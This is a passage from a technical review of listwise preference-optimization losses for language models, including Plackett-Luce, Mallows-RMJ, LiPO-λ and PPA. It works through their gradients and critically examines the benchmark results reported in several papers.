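The gradient from the full ranking pushes A's reward up about four times as strongly as the gradient from the extreme pair, and pushes D's down about five times as strongly. The model already assigns a high probability to A beating D, but a much lower one to A beating B, C and D together, or to D losing at every stage.

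The middle responses also receive gradients, which depend heavily on how much of the ranking the loss includes. If the rater names only the best response, training lowers B more than any other, although the rater gave it an 8. The formula is still correct, because over many rankings from raters with these strengths, B would come first four times in fifteen, and the upward pushes on those occasions would exactly cancel the downward ones. With a single ranking per prompt, however, the cancellation has to come from similar responses to other prompts. Recording that B came second fixes the problem for B directly.

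The third choice, C over D, does the same for C. A top-2 loss lowers C's reward twice as much as D's because C has the higher reward. With the third choice included, most of the reduction falls on D, and C's reward hardly changes.

None of these numbers depend on the sizes of the rater's scores.

### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Plackett-Luce is one of many models of choice. Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) can use any choice model that assigns probabilities to ranked choices. It treats the prompt as the context of a choice, the responses as the options and the language model's implicit rewards as the options' values. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded judgments under the selected choice model.

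In the choice model, the prompt and the list may influence the rater's choice only through the responses' rewards. The likelihood must be simple enough to compute and differentiate, and the data must determine the rewards, apart from changes such as adding a constant to all of them.

The recipe separates two decisions: how to compute a reward from the language model, and how rewards determine choices. Names like DPO and SimPO each refer to a combination of the two. Both methods use Bradley-Terry choices, but SimPO replaces DPO's log-ratio reward with the average log-probability per token. Tang and Feng instead changed the choice model and kept DPO's reward in all their new methods.

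### A choice model based on order alone

Their alternative to Plackett-Luce belongs to the Mallows family, in which there is one central ranking and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it. The version they use, Mallows-RMJ, measures distance with a quantity called the reverse major index. Most Mallows models require a sum over every possible ranking, but this one has a short formula. The chance that a rater picks a response as the best of n is

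φ^d / (1 + φ + φ² + ... + φ^(n−1)),

where d is the number of responses in the list that the central ranking places above it, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how scattered the judgments are.

If φ is 0.5 and the central ranking is A, B, C, D, the chances of coming first under Mallows-RMJ are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, the same as in the running example. The models differ when the rater compares only two responses. Under Plackett-Luce, A beats B two times in three and D eight times in nine. Under Mallows-RMJ, A beats either of them two times in three, because only the order of the two responses in the central ranking matters, not the gap between them.

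The model is an odd description of how people rank. When φ is 0.5, the ranking B, C, D, A has a probability of 0.10 and B, A, C, D only 0.025, so a rater who fails to put A first is four times as likely to rank it last, with the others in order, as to swap it with B. Tang and Feng chose the model because its formulas are simple, and its success in training is weak evidence that raters behave this way.

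The formula needs two changes before it can train a language model. It counts pairs that are in the wrong order, and a count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each count with the logistic function σ of the reward gap. For the top two of five responses, numbered from best to worst, the loss becomes

−log φ × [4σ(r(2) − r(1)) + σ(r(3) − r(2)) + σ(r(4) − r(2)) + σ(r(5) − r(2))].

They also have to estimate φ for every prompt. Following earlier work, they use the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, so prompts on which the model is more certain get more weight. This entropy measures the model's uncertainty rather than the raters' disagreement.

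After smoothing, the loss does depend on the sizes of the gaps, but differently from DPO. The DPO weight on a pair is the probability w that the model gives to the wrong order. The Mallows weight is w(1 − w), which is largest when the two rewards are equal and shrinks as the gap between them grows in either direction. The two weights differ most when the model gives the labelled order a low probability. If a rater puts D above A but the model's odds are 8 to 1 for A, the pair has a weight of 0.89 under DPO and 0.10 under the Mallows loss. Labels that the model strongly contradicts therefore have little effect on training with the Mallows loss. This protects against wrong labels but makes the model's confident mistakes harder to correct.

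### Results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Tang and Feng started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had a Skywork reward model rank them, so no human judged any of the training lists. The pairwise methods trained on only the best and worst responses in each list, except for one version of DPO that used all seven pairs implied by the top-2 ranking.

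The main test, AlpacaEval 2, compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for answer length, because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Arena-Hard does the same comparison with 500 technical prompts and answers from an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4.1-mini judged both tests, and all results are percentages.

| Loss | Judgments used | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
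|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 24.76 | 24.40 | 23.6 |
| DPO | Extreme pair | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | Extreme pair | 44.15 | 38.84 | 33.5 |
| DPO | All pairs from top 2 | 33.02 | 38.47 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | Best only | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | Top 2 | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | Extreme pair | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | Best only | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 |
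| Mallows | Top 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 |

Mallows top-2 has the highest raw win rate, nearly 13 points above DPO's. On the length-controlled measure, it leads DPO by only 0.7 points and trails SimPO by 2.2. Much of its raw advantage over DPO probably comes from longer answers, since its two win rates are 11 points apart while DPO's are almost equal. Tang and Feng emphasize a lead of four length-controlled points over IPO, another pairwise method. They leave DPO and SimPO out of that comparison because they count both as special cases of their own framework.

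The table also allows a rough comparison between the effects of the choice model and the depth of the ranking. Replacing the DPO loss with the Mallows loss on the same extreme pairs raises the raw win rate by 8.5 points. Using top-2 rankings instead of extreme pairs with the Mallows loss adds another 4.3. About two-thirds of the raw gain therefore needs no judgments beyond the best and worst. After length control, however, changing the loss lowers the win rate by 1.9 points, while the deeper ranking raises it by 2.6.

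With the Plackett-Luce loss, deeper rankings made hardly any difference, and adding the second-best response to the best-only judgment slightly lowered both AlpacaEval figures. Deeper rankings helped with the Mallows loss, so the results don't show that an extra place in the ranking is valuable regardless of the loss used.

DPO on all seven pairs did worst of the trained models after length control, even though it used the same judgments as Plackett-Luce top-2. A likely reason is that each list produced seven training pairs instead of one, so the model went through far more updates on the same text. Selection bias can't explain the result, because the seven pairs compare each of the top two responses with everything ranked below it, and estimates from such pairs are consistent under Plackett-Luce.

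The results for other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, Mallows top-2 beat DPO on the raw win rate (59.8 against 56.1) but lost after length control (55.6 against 58.0). On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it clearly beat DPO on both measures (29.6 against 23.3 after length control), but SimPO did better on Arena-Hard.

Changing the Arena-Hard judge from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5-mini also removed one of the main gains for Llama. With the new judge, Mallows top-2 scored 25.8 percent, DPO 25.9, and the Mallows loss with extreme pairs 27.4. On Gemma, Mallows top-2 kept a small lead over DPO, 51.0 percent to 49.4, but the margins of error overlapped.

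### Why the top two beat longer rankings

Tang and Feng also varied how much of each five-response ranking the Mallows loss used.

| Judgments used | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 |
| Top 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 |
| Top 3 | 41.05 | 52.59 | 37.7 |
| Top 4, which fixes the full order | 39.92 | 51.08 | 37.4 |

The evidence for using two places comes mainly from the length-controlled win rates. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, too large to distinguish the four versions, and using three places gives a slightly higher score on Arena-Hard. With lists of three, adding the second place lowered both AlpacaEval figures.

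Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks are harder to judge and so add noise. Human raters do tend to be less consistent at lower ranks, but a reward model produced these rankings. Noise here can only mean that the reward model orders similar responses differently from the judge used in the evaluation. That is plausible, because five samples from one model may include several of nearly equal quality.

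Another possible explanation comes from the Mallows formula. When the loss uses only the best response, it compares that response with each of the other four. With the full ranking, it compares only neighbours, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, so it never compares the best response directly with the worst. Lengthening the ranking replaces easy comparisons with close ones, which the reward model is most likely to get wrong. Plackett-Luce still compares each response with everything below it, so its best depth may differ. Tang and Feng tested it only at one and two places.

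A later experiment suggests that neither loss is the best available. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compared Plackett-Luce DPO and the Mallows loss with a new family of ranking losses, derived from measures of how much the distributions of highly and poorly ranked responses differ. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on lists of five responses, repeating the training with five random seeds. Two of the new losses consistently beat both choice-model losses at ranking and generating responses. A reward model again supplied the rankings, and they kept only lists whose neighbouring scores were well apart, which removes many of the close calls that may have hurt the longer rankings.

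One of the two winning losses divides its pushes among the responses much as Plackett-Luce does. At the start of training on a list of four, its pushes on the rewards are in the proportions −0.50, −0.25, +0.11 and +0.64, roughly proportional to the Plackett-Luce gradients of −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08. The main difference is that its pushes shrink once a reward is far from zero in either direction, much as the Mallows pushes shrink for large gaps. The other winning loss's pushes don't shrink this way, so shrinking can't fully explain why these two losses won.

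### Ties and quality levels

Raters often sort responses into levels instead of a strict order. Suppose a rater marks A and B as good and C and D as bad, without ordering either pair. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of this judgment is the sum over the two ways in which A and B could take the top places,

8/15 × 4/7 + 4/15 × 8/11 = 0.499.

The order of C and D doesn't matter, because the probabilities of their possible orders add up to one. With k good responses the sum has k! terms, which becomes impractical for long lists. In *Mult-DPO* (2026), Zhu, Steck and colleagues propose a substitute for recommender systems, where a user may have liked dozens of items. They use the probability that k independent draws, each choosing an item with probability proportional to its strength, produce every good item exactly once. For A and B that is 2 × 8/15 × 4/15, or 0.284.

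The substitute probability is never higher than the exact one, so the new loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. The two losses differ by at most (k − 1) × log(1 + G/H), where G is the total strength of the good items and H is the total strength of the bad ones. The approximation therefore tends to be closest when the bad items are strong relative to the good ones, and it can get worse as the model learns to tell good items from bad.

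The two losses can also push a response's reward in opposite directions, which matters more in practice for preference training. In the example, the exact loss raises the rewards of both good responses, with gradients of −0.184 for A and −0.384 for B. The substitute loss raises B's reward but slightly lowers A's, with gradients of −0.467 for B and +0.067 for A. It reaches its minimum when all the good items have equal strengths, so it treats a missing order as equal quality. That is appropriate if the rater meant to declare a tie, but not if the rater wasn't asked for an order. With lists of four or five, developers can easily compute the exact sum and don't need the substitute.

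Either approach extends to several quality levels by treating the top level as good and everything below it as bad, then repeating this for the next level among the remaining responses. If A is excellent, B and C are acceptable and D is poor, the judgment is equivalent to "A first, D last", and both have an exact probability of 0.325. The method therefore also handles best-and-worst judgments.

Most experiments on ranking losses do not use ratings from people, but Zhu, Steck and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens. They compared training on four rating levels with training on a split between good and bad. With four levels, a model of 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.073, up from 0.065 with two, on a standard measure of recommendation quality that gives most credit for relevant items near the top. A model of 3 billion parameters also improved. The results support keeping graded human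 judgments, at least for recommendations. But they may not carry over to long answers that raters have read and compared, because a film title is only a few words long and the negative items included films that the user had never rated.

### Judgments on several criteria

One response can be more accurate than another but less clear. Ranking the two requires deciding how to weigh accuracy against clarity. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) avoid this decision in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Their method, POLPO, ranks one response above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It leaves all other pairs unordered.

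Suppose three programs take three tests. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first is clearly better than the third, but the second passes a test that both others fail and fails one that both pass, so it could rank anywhere. Three complete rankings fit these results, and POLPO adds their Plackett-Luce probabilities. In this case the sum equals the Bradley-Terry probability that the first program beats the third, so the second has no effect. With more comparisons, the resulting loss usually differs from a sum of separate pairwise losses.

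Automatic checks, rather than people, produced the comparisons in these experiments. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and measured the percentage of problems for which the model's program passed every test. One baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average.

| Method | What it learned from | 0.6B model | 4B model |
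|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 |
| DPO | Each clear improvement as a separate pair | 39.7 | 66.3 |
| POLPO | Order by share of tests passed | 42.0 | 67.4 |
| POLPO | All clear improvements jointly | 44.7 | 67.9 |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of comparison, so they test whether modelling the comparisons jointly helps. Joint modelling gained 5 points on the small model and 1.7 on the larger one, where the variation between training runs was about 0.8 points. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the scores were almost equal, at 61.3 against 61.0 percent. Joint modelling seems useful for some tasks, but not enough to replace pairwise losses.

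Human raters could supply such partial orders by scoring accuracy, clarity and safety separately. But clear improvements become rarer as criteria are added. If the criteria were unrelated and had no ties, one of two responses would beat the other on all of them half the time with two criteria, a quarter of the time with three, and one time in sixteen with five. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns nothing from a list with no clear improvements. In practice, good responses tend to be good in several ways, so clear improvements would probably be more common than this.

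### Allowing for wrong rankings

Plackett-Luce already expects some randomness in the rankings, but careless raters and faulty reward models can produce more errors than it allows for. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train against the possibility that a small share ρ of the probability belongs to some other ranking, chosen to be as damaging as possible. Their loss is

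(1 − ρ) × (loss for the recorded ranking) + ρ × (loss for the worst possible ranking).

The worst ranking is provably always the reverse of the model's current order, so sorting the responses finds it without checking all K! orders. In the running example, the worst ranking is D, C, B, A, with a loss of log 315, or 5.75. Setting ρ to 0.05 raises the total loss for the ranking A, B, C, D from 1.59 to 1.80 and reduces the upward push on A from 0.467 to 0.355.

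The correction limits the model's confidence. If a fixed judge always puts A above D, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, whereas the robust loss reaches its minimum at odds of 19 to 1 with two responses and ρ at 0.05. This makes the correction useful for rankings from a reward model. But it doesn't filter out wrong labels. If the recorded ranking is the reverse of the model's order, the two parts of the loss are identical, so the ranking has its full effect.

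Wu and colleagues deliberately added errors to the training rankings and tested the method on UltraFeedback lists of four responses. They used Kendall's tau to compare the trained models' rankings with clean ones. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Errors in the training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
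| Wrong response moved to the top in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response moved to the top in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss did slightly worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce on clean data and less than 0.01 better under moderate errors. Its clearest gain came when every list had a wrong response at the top, but none of the models ranked responses well in that condition. With ρ raised to 0.10, the robust loss did worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in all four conditions.

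Plackett-Luce beat pairwise DPO in every row, including the one with clean labels. But on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO did slightly better with clean labels (0.298 against 0.288), so the advantage of whole rankings may depend on model size.

Wu and colleagues also tried online training, in which the model keeps generating new responses and a reward model ranks them. For Qwen3-8B, the correction helped more than longer lists did. Without the correction, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's answer in 25.0 percent of cases with lists of two and 23.8 percent with lists of four. With ρ at 0.05, the figures were 27.7 and 28.9 percent.

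### Rankings of images

The same likelihood works for models that generate images. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a Plackett-Luce version of DPO for diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. The method, Diffusion-LPO, consistently outperformed pairwise DPO on visual quality and agreement with preferences, in tasks that included generating images from text, editing them and adapting to personal taste.

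Bai and colleagues collected users' feedback on images for the same caption and combined it into a ranked list. The underlying preferences are human, unlike those in the experiments by Tang and Feng, but a list built this way isn't the same as one that a single person ranked from top to bottom. If the feedback comes from several users, the combined order can also hide disagreements between them. The results therefore show that a listwise loss can make good use of existing human feedback on images, but they are weaker evidence on whether it is worth asking people to rank whole lists.

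### Compute and memory

Evaluating the formulas for these losses takes very little time compared with running the language model on the responses, even when the formulas sum over many rankings. POLPO computes its sum exactly by working through subsets of responses instead of listing every order. This calculation added less than 0.1 percent to training time in the coding experiments.

Tang and Feng's training times on seven H100 processors were roughly proportional to the number of responses the model processed per prompt. Training took 1.5 hours on extreme pairs, which have two responses, and 3.5 hours on whole lists, which have five, whether the loss was Plackett-Luce or Mallows and however many places it used. Training on the seven separate pairs, which contain fourteen responses counting repeats, took 11.5 hours. A listwise loss is therefore much faster than treating the pairs as separate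 examples, because the model processes each response only once.

Mallows top-2 also matched DPO's full-data results on AlpacaEval after about 40 percent of its training data, but this saved no computing time. Its full run took 3.5 hours, so 40 percent of it would take about 1.4 hours, almost the same as DPO's total.

Memory can be a tighter limit, because the gradient for each response depends on the rewards of all of them. Storing the intermediate results for five long responses leaves room for fewer prompts in each batch. Developers who run out of memory can first compute the rewards without storing anything else, work out the gradients (−0.467 for A, −0.162 for B and so on), and then process the responses one at a time, using the gradient for each. This requires one extra pass over each response.

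Responses in a list share a prompt, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result. Zhu, Steck and colleagues found that this kept Mult-DPO's training time close to that of ordinary DPO, because their prompts were long and the recommended items were short. It saves less time when training an assistant whose answers are longer than the prompts.

The computation required grows faster when developers represent groups of raters with different tastes. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models to the same rankings. Three models and four responses would require twelve full passes per list at each step, so the method estimates many of the rewards using gradients instead of computing them all directly.

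## Training on all the pairs in a ranking

Developers can also train on a whole ranking without a choice model for rankings. They split the ranking into all its pairs and apply the ordinary pairwise loss to each. The best-known example is InstructGPT, from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, because this collects comparisons faster than showing two at a time. They then trained a reward model on every pair, 6 from a ranking of four and 36 from a ranking of nine.

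Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response in a list of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight separate times during that pass. They therefore put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so that the pairs contribute to a single update. This also saves computation, since a list of nine takes 9 forward passes through the model instead of 72.

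Tang and Feng ran DPO on seven separate pairs per list, which may have had the same problem. InstructGPT is not evidence that training on all pairs works better than training on only the best and worst responses, because Ouyang and colleagues did not report a reward model trained only on those two.

### Dividing by the number of pairs

The InstructGPT loss for a list of K responses is the average of the pairwise losses:

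−(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × (the sum of log σ(reward gap) over all pairs).

In the running example, with strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the three pairs that contain A have weights of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. Without the division, A's gradient is −(1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9), or −0.644.

| Response | Extreme pair | All pairs, summed | All pairs, averaged | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.111 | −0.644 | −0.107 | −0.467 |
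| B | 0 | −0.200 | −0.033 | −0.162 |
| C | 0 | +0.200 | +0.033 | +0.086 |
| D | +0.111 | +0.644 | +0.107 | +0.543 |

After averaging, the pushes on A and D are almost the same as those from the extreme pair, but B and C now get a push too.

If every list has the same length, dividing the summed loss by the number of pairs hardly matters, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients. When lengths vary, a list of nine has six times the weight of a list of four if losses are summed, and the same weight if they are averaged. Fitted as pairs, a ranking of nearly equal responses carries about as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons for a list of four and 10.8 for a list of nine. Giving the longer list three times the weight therefore produces the most precise estimates, and dividing the summed loss by K + 1 does this. The advantage of averaging is that every prompt counts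 equally, however many responses the raters saw.

### Weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

Equal weights within a list treat putting B above A as the same kind of mistake as putting D above A. Search-engine researchers have a long tradition of distinguishing such mistakes, in a field called learning to rank. Their usual measure of a ranking is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each item has a gain, which grows with its quality label, and each place in the ranking has a discount, which shrinks the gain of items further down:

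DCG = the sum over all items of (2^label − 1) / log₂(1 + place).

NDCG is this total divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Labels normally lie between 0 and 1, so the rater's scores of 9, 8, 7 and 2 need rescaling. Dividing by ten gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The gains are then 0.866, 0.741, 0.625 and 0.149. The discounts multiply the gains in the first four places by 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. In the correct order, the DCG is 1.710. Swapping A and B lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.973, swapping A and D lowers it to 0.761, and reversing the whole list lowers it only slightly further, to 0.752.

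Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, brought this idea to preference training. Their method, LiPO-λ, applies the DPO loss to all pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by the amount that DCG would change if the two responses traded places:

weight = (difference in gain) × (difference in discount).

The gains come from the labels, but the places come from the model's current order, so the weights change during training. If the model already has A, B, C and D in the right order, the weights are as follows.

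| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in discount | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.125 | 0.369 | 0.046 | 6% |
| B over C | 0.117 | 0.131 | 0.015 | 2% |
| C over D | 0.476 | 0.069 | 0.033 | 4% |
| A over C | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.121 | 16% |
| B over D | 0.592 | 0.200 | 0.119 | 16% |
| A over D | 0.717 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 55% |

LiPO-λ gives A over D 27 times the weight of B over C and 9 times that of A over B. These weights multiply the push that each pair gets from the pairwise loss. A over D supplies about 7 percent of the total push on the rewards with equal weights, and about 36 percent with LiPO-λ. LiPO-λ therefore uses all the pairs but moves training part of the way back towards the best and worst responses.

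Giving close pairs little weight also limits the harm from wrong labels. Pairs that the model clearly misorders get more weight. If the model put D first and left the others in order, the combined weight of the three pairs containing D would rise from 0.56 to 0.83.

### What Liu and colleagues found

Liu and colleagues used two datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of helpful dialogues from Anthropic. People had compared pairs of responses in both datasets, but nobody ranked the lists of responses used for training. Instead, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters learned to predict the human choices, with 73 percent accuracy on summaries and 70 percent on dialogues. It then compared every pair among eight responses sampled from a model with 770 million parameters. Each response's label was its average chance of winning these comparisons.

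They trained the small model on these lists and measured how often its answers beat the reference answers in the datasets. The judge in the next table is PaLM 2, a separate language model. The labelling model gave higher scores to every method, but its scores are less informative because training optimized for that model's preferences.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
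| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The 3.1-point lead on dialogues is larger than the margins of error, about 1 point for each figure, but the lead on summaries is not clearly larger. When Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model instead, LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogues.

Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. Three people judged each set of answers, one from each of the three methods, and picked the best. For summaries, the majority picked LiPO-λ in 40 percent of cases, all-pairs DPO in 19 percent and Plackett-Luce in 16 percent. For dialogues, the shares were 27, 20 and 20 percent. With the larger model, LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO on summaries shrank from 21 points to 2, with shares of 27 and 25 percent.

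Liu and colleagues didn't compare training on all pairs with training on only the best and worst responses. They did vary the length of the lists and found that most methods improved with more than two responses, LiPO-λ most reliably. But their lists of two held two sampled responses, which may be close in quality, rather than the best and worst of eight.

One experiment with LiPO-λ used rankings made by people. It took about 2,600 training prompts, each with exactly three ranked responses, from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. LiPO-λ won 27.1 percent of comparisons with the reference answers, all-pairs DPO won 25.5 percent and Plackett-Luce won 23.5 percent. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two and a half prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The result is encouraging, but a difference this small could easily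 be chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute LiPO-λ's success partly to its use of label values, which DPO and Plackett-Luce ignore. They found that performance fell on both datasets when they gave every pair the same difference in gain. But this change removed both the spacing of the scores and the distinction between responses one rank apart and responses seven ranks apart. A cleaner test would replace the labels with evenly spaced ones in the same order. The OpenAssistant experiment used such labels, converting ranks into the same three values for every prompt, but it was too small to show whether the method still helps.

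### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

LiPO-λ uses NDCG to weight pairs. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on NDCG more directly. NDCG depends only on the order of the rewards, and a small change in one reward usually leaves that order unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which their method, PPA, has to work around.

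PPA replaces the exact sort with a soft one, in which each response has a probability of taking each place. For place i in a list of K, the probability of response j is proportional to e raised to

((K + 1 − 2i) × r(j) − the sum of the gaps between r(j) and every other reward) / T.

T is a temperature, and lower values bring the result closer to an exact sort. With T at 1 and strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities of taking first place are 64 percent for A, 32 for B, 4 for C and 0.1 for D. The gain in first place is the average of the four responses' gains weighted by these probabilities, about 0.82, compared with A's 0.866 under an exact sort. Raising A's reward gives A more of the weight and increases the total, so training has a gradient to follow.

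The responses' probabilities for any one place in the ranking add up to one, but a single response's probabilities across all the places may not. PPA rescales the probabilities until both sums equal one. Rescaling raised the share of comparisons won by a model of half a billion parameters from 57.3 to 64.3 percent. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, avoid rescaling by using a sorting network, which repeatedly compares neighbouring responses and partly swaps them, producing probabilities for which both sums already equal one.

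A reward model called ArmoRM labelled all the training lists in the PPA paper, although the paper's title mentions human judgments. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Zhao and colleagues combined four existing responses with five from a version of Llama-3-8B. They kept the two highest-scoring responses, the two lowest-scoring and four of the other five. The following figures show how often the trained model beat its own SFT version on two tests. A reward model that compares two responses at a time judged the first, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the second, AlpacaEval.

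| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, reward model | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, reward model | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, extreme pair | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.3 | 58.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| DPO, each other response against worst | | | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| DPO, all 28 pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
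| LiPO-λ | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

On Mistral-7B, training on all pairs scored 13 points higher than training on only the extreme pair with one judge and 8 points higher with the other. On the small Qwen model, it scored 3 points higher with the reward model as judge and 0.7 points lower on AlpacaEval, effectively a tie. Zhao and colleagues did not report an extreme-pair result for Llama-3.1-8B, but on that model PPA scored 1.7 points higher than all pairs on AlpacaEval and 1.5 points lower on Arena-Hard.

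Differences of a few points among the methods that use the whole list are weak evidence that one is better than another. Zhao and colleagues also tested RankNet, an older search method that uses the same pairwise logistic loss as all-pairs DPO. On Mistral-7B, RankNet scored 86.9 on AlpacaEval and all-pairs DPO scored 82.8, but they do not explain how their two versions differ. This 4.1-point gap is nearly as large as PPA's lead over all-pairs DPO.

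In the human evaluation, 20 raters made 300 comparisons across three match-ups. They preferred PPA to the SFT model 68 percent of the time, to DPO 55 percent and to LiPO-λ 54 percent. If each match-up had 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so only the win over the SFT model is clear.

### Why the whole list helped

Zhao and colleagues first explained the extreme pair's poor results in an earlier version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024). They argued that a model needs a variety of rejected responses, because the worst one is often too obviously bad to teach it much. As evidence, they reported that comparing the best response with each of the others worked about as well as using all the pairs. The later version adds the reverse experiment, which compares every other response with the worst. The worst response is still the only rejected one, but the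 results on Mistral-7B were 10 to 11 points better than with the extreme pair. A lack of variety among the rejected responses therefore can't be the main reason the extreme pair does poorly.

The later version concludes that the number of responses matters more than the number of comparisons. This fits the Mistral results better, since 7 comparisons did about as well as 28 as long as they covered all eight responses. On the small Qwen model, most of the benefit came from adding two middle responses. With all pairs, the win rate was 60.8 percent for lists of two responses, 63.3 for four, 63.0 for six and 63.8 for eight.

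The choice of loss also mattered there. SLiC, a method that stops pushing two responses apart once their reward gap reaches 1, had a win rate of 63.4 percent using only the extreme pair. That was almost as good as DPO with all 28 pairs, though SLiC was 1.5 points behind by the scores of the second reward model that Zhao and colleagues used as a judge.

Using more responses also means training on more text. Training Mistral-7B on the extreme pair took about three and a half hours, while training it on all pairs took more than twelve. No one trained the extreme-pair model for the extra nine hours, for example by adding more prompts.

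The extreme-pair model seems not to have moved far from where it started. Its AlpacaEval answers were only 6 percent longer than the SFT model's, compared with 27 percent for all pairs and 35 percent for PPA. Its results also depended heavily on β, which controls how far DPO lets the model move. These are the win rates on Mistral-7B with the reward model as judge.

| β | Extreme pair | All pairs |
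|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 79.2 |
| 0.05 | 66.4 | 85.3 |
| 0.01 | 71.9 | 72.7 |

At the lowest β tested, training on all pairs and training on only the best and worst responses scored less than a point apart overall, although all pairs still led by 8 points on AlpacaEval. The extreme pair kept improving as β fell, so a value below the tested range might have narrowed the overall gap further. The best and worst of nine responses from several models are easy to tell apart, so a lower β probably helps by delaying the point at which the reward gap becomes wide and the gradient shrinks. A higher β partly corrects the inflated odds of extreme pairs from noisy raters, but it made the results worse here.

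Answer length may also account for part of the AlpacaEval results. Zhao and colleagues give average answer lengths for eight methods on Mistral-7B, and the four with the longest answers also have the highest AlpacaEval win rates. They did not report length-controlled win rates for this comparison. The other judge's results don't follow length as closely, so length probably doesn't fully explain the advantage over training on only the extreme pair, but it could easily explain the smaller differences between methods.

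### Whether NDCG itself is the reason

Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO is poorly suited to lists because a low loss doesn't guarantee the right order. In their example, three responses, listed from best to worst, have rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The last two are in the wrong order, but the average loss over the three pairs is only 0.662. For a single pair, any loss below log 2 (0.693) guarantees the right order. The example shows only that log 2 is the wrong threshold for a list. A pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least log 2, so an average below a third of that, 0.231, does guarantee that all three pairs are in the right order.

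Their second argument concerns pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order. They prove that training on NDCG corrects more of these pairs than DPO does, but the proof depends mostly on the assumption that NDCG training changes the reward gaps more consistently, relative to the average change. Their measurements on trained models also show PPA correcting more pairs, which is better evidence than the proof.

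Zhao and colleagues found that win rates tended to fall as they lowered the temperature and the smooth version approached true NDCG, although a closer approximation should produce better models if NDCG is the right target. They suggest that an exact sort forces apart responses of similar quality and leaves flat regions with no gradient. Whatever the cause, the smoothing that makes PPA trainable also seems to contribute to its performance.

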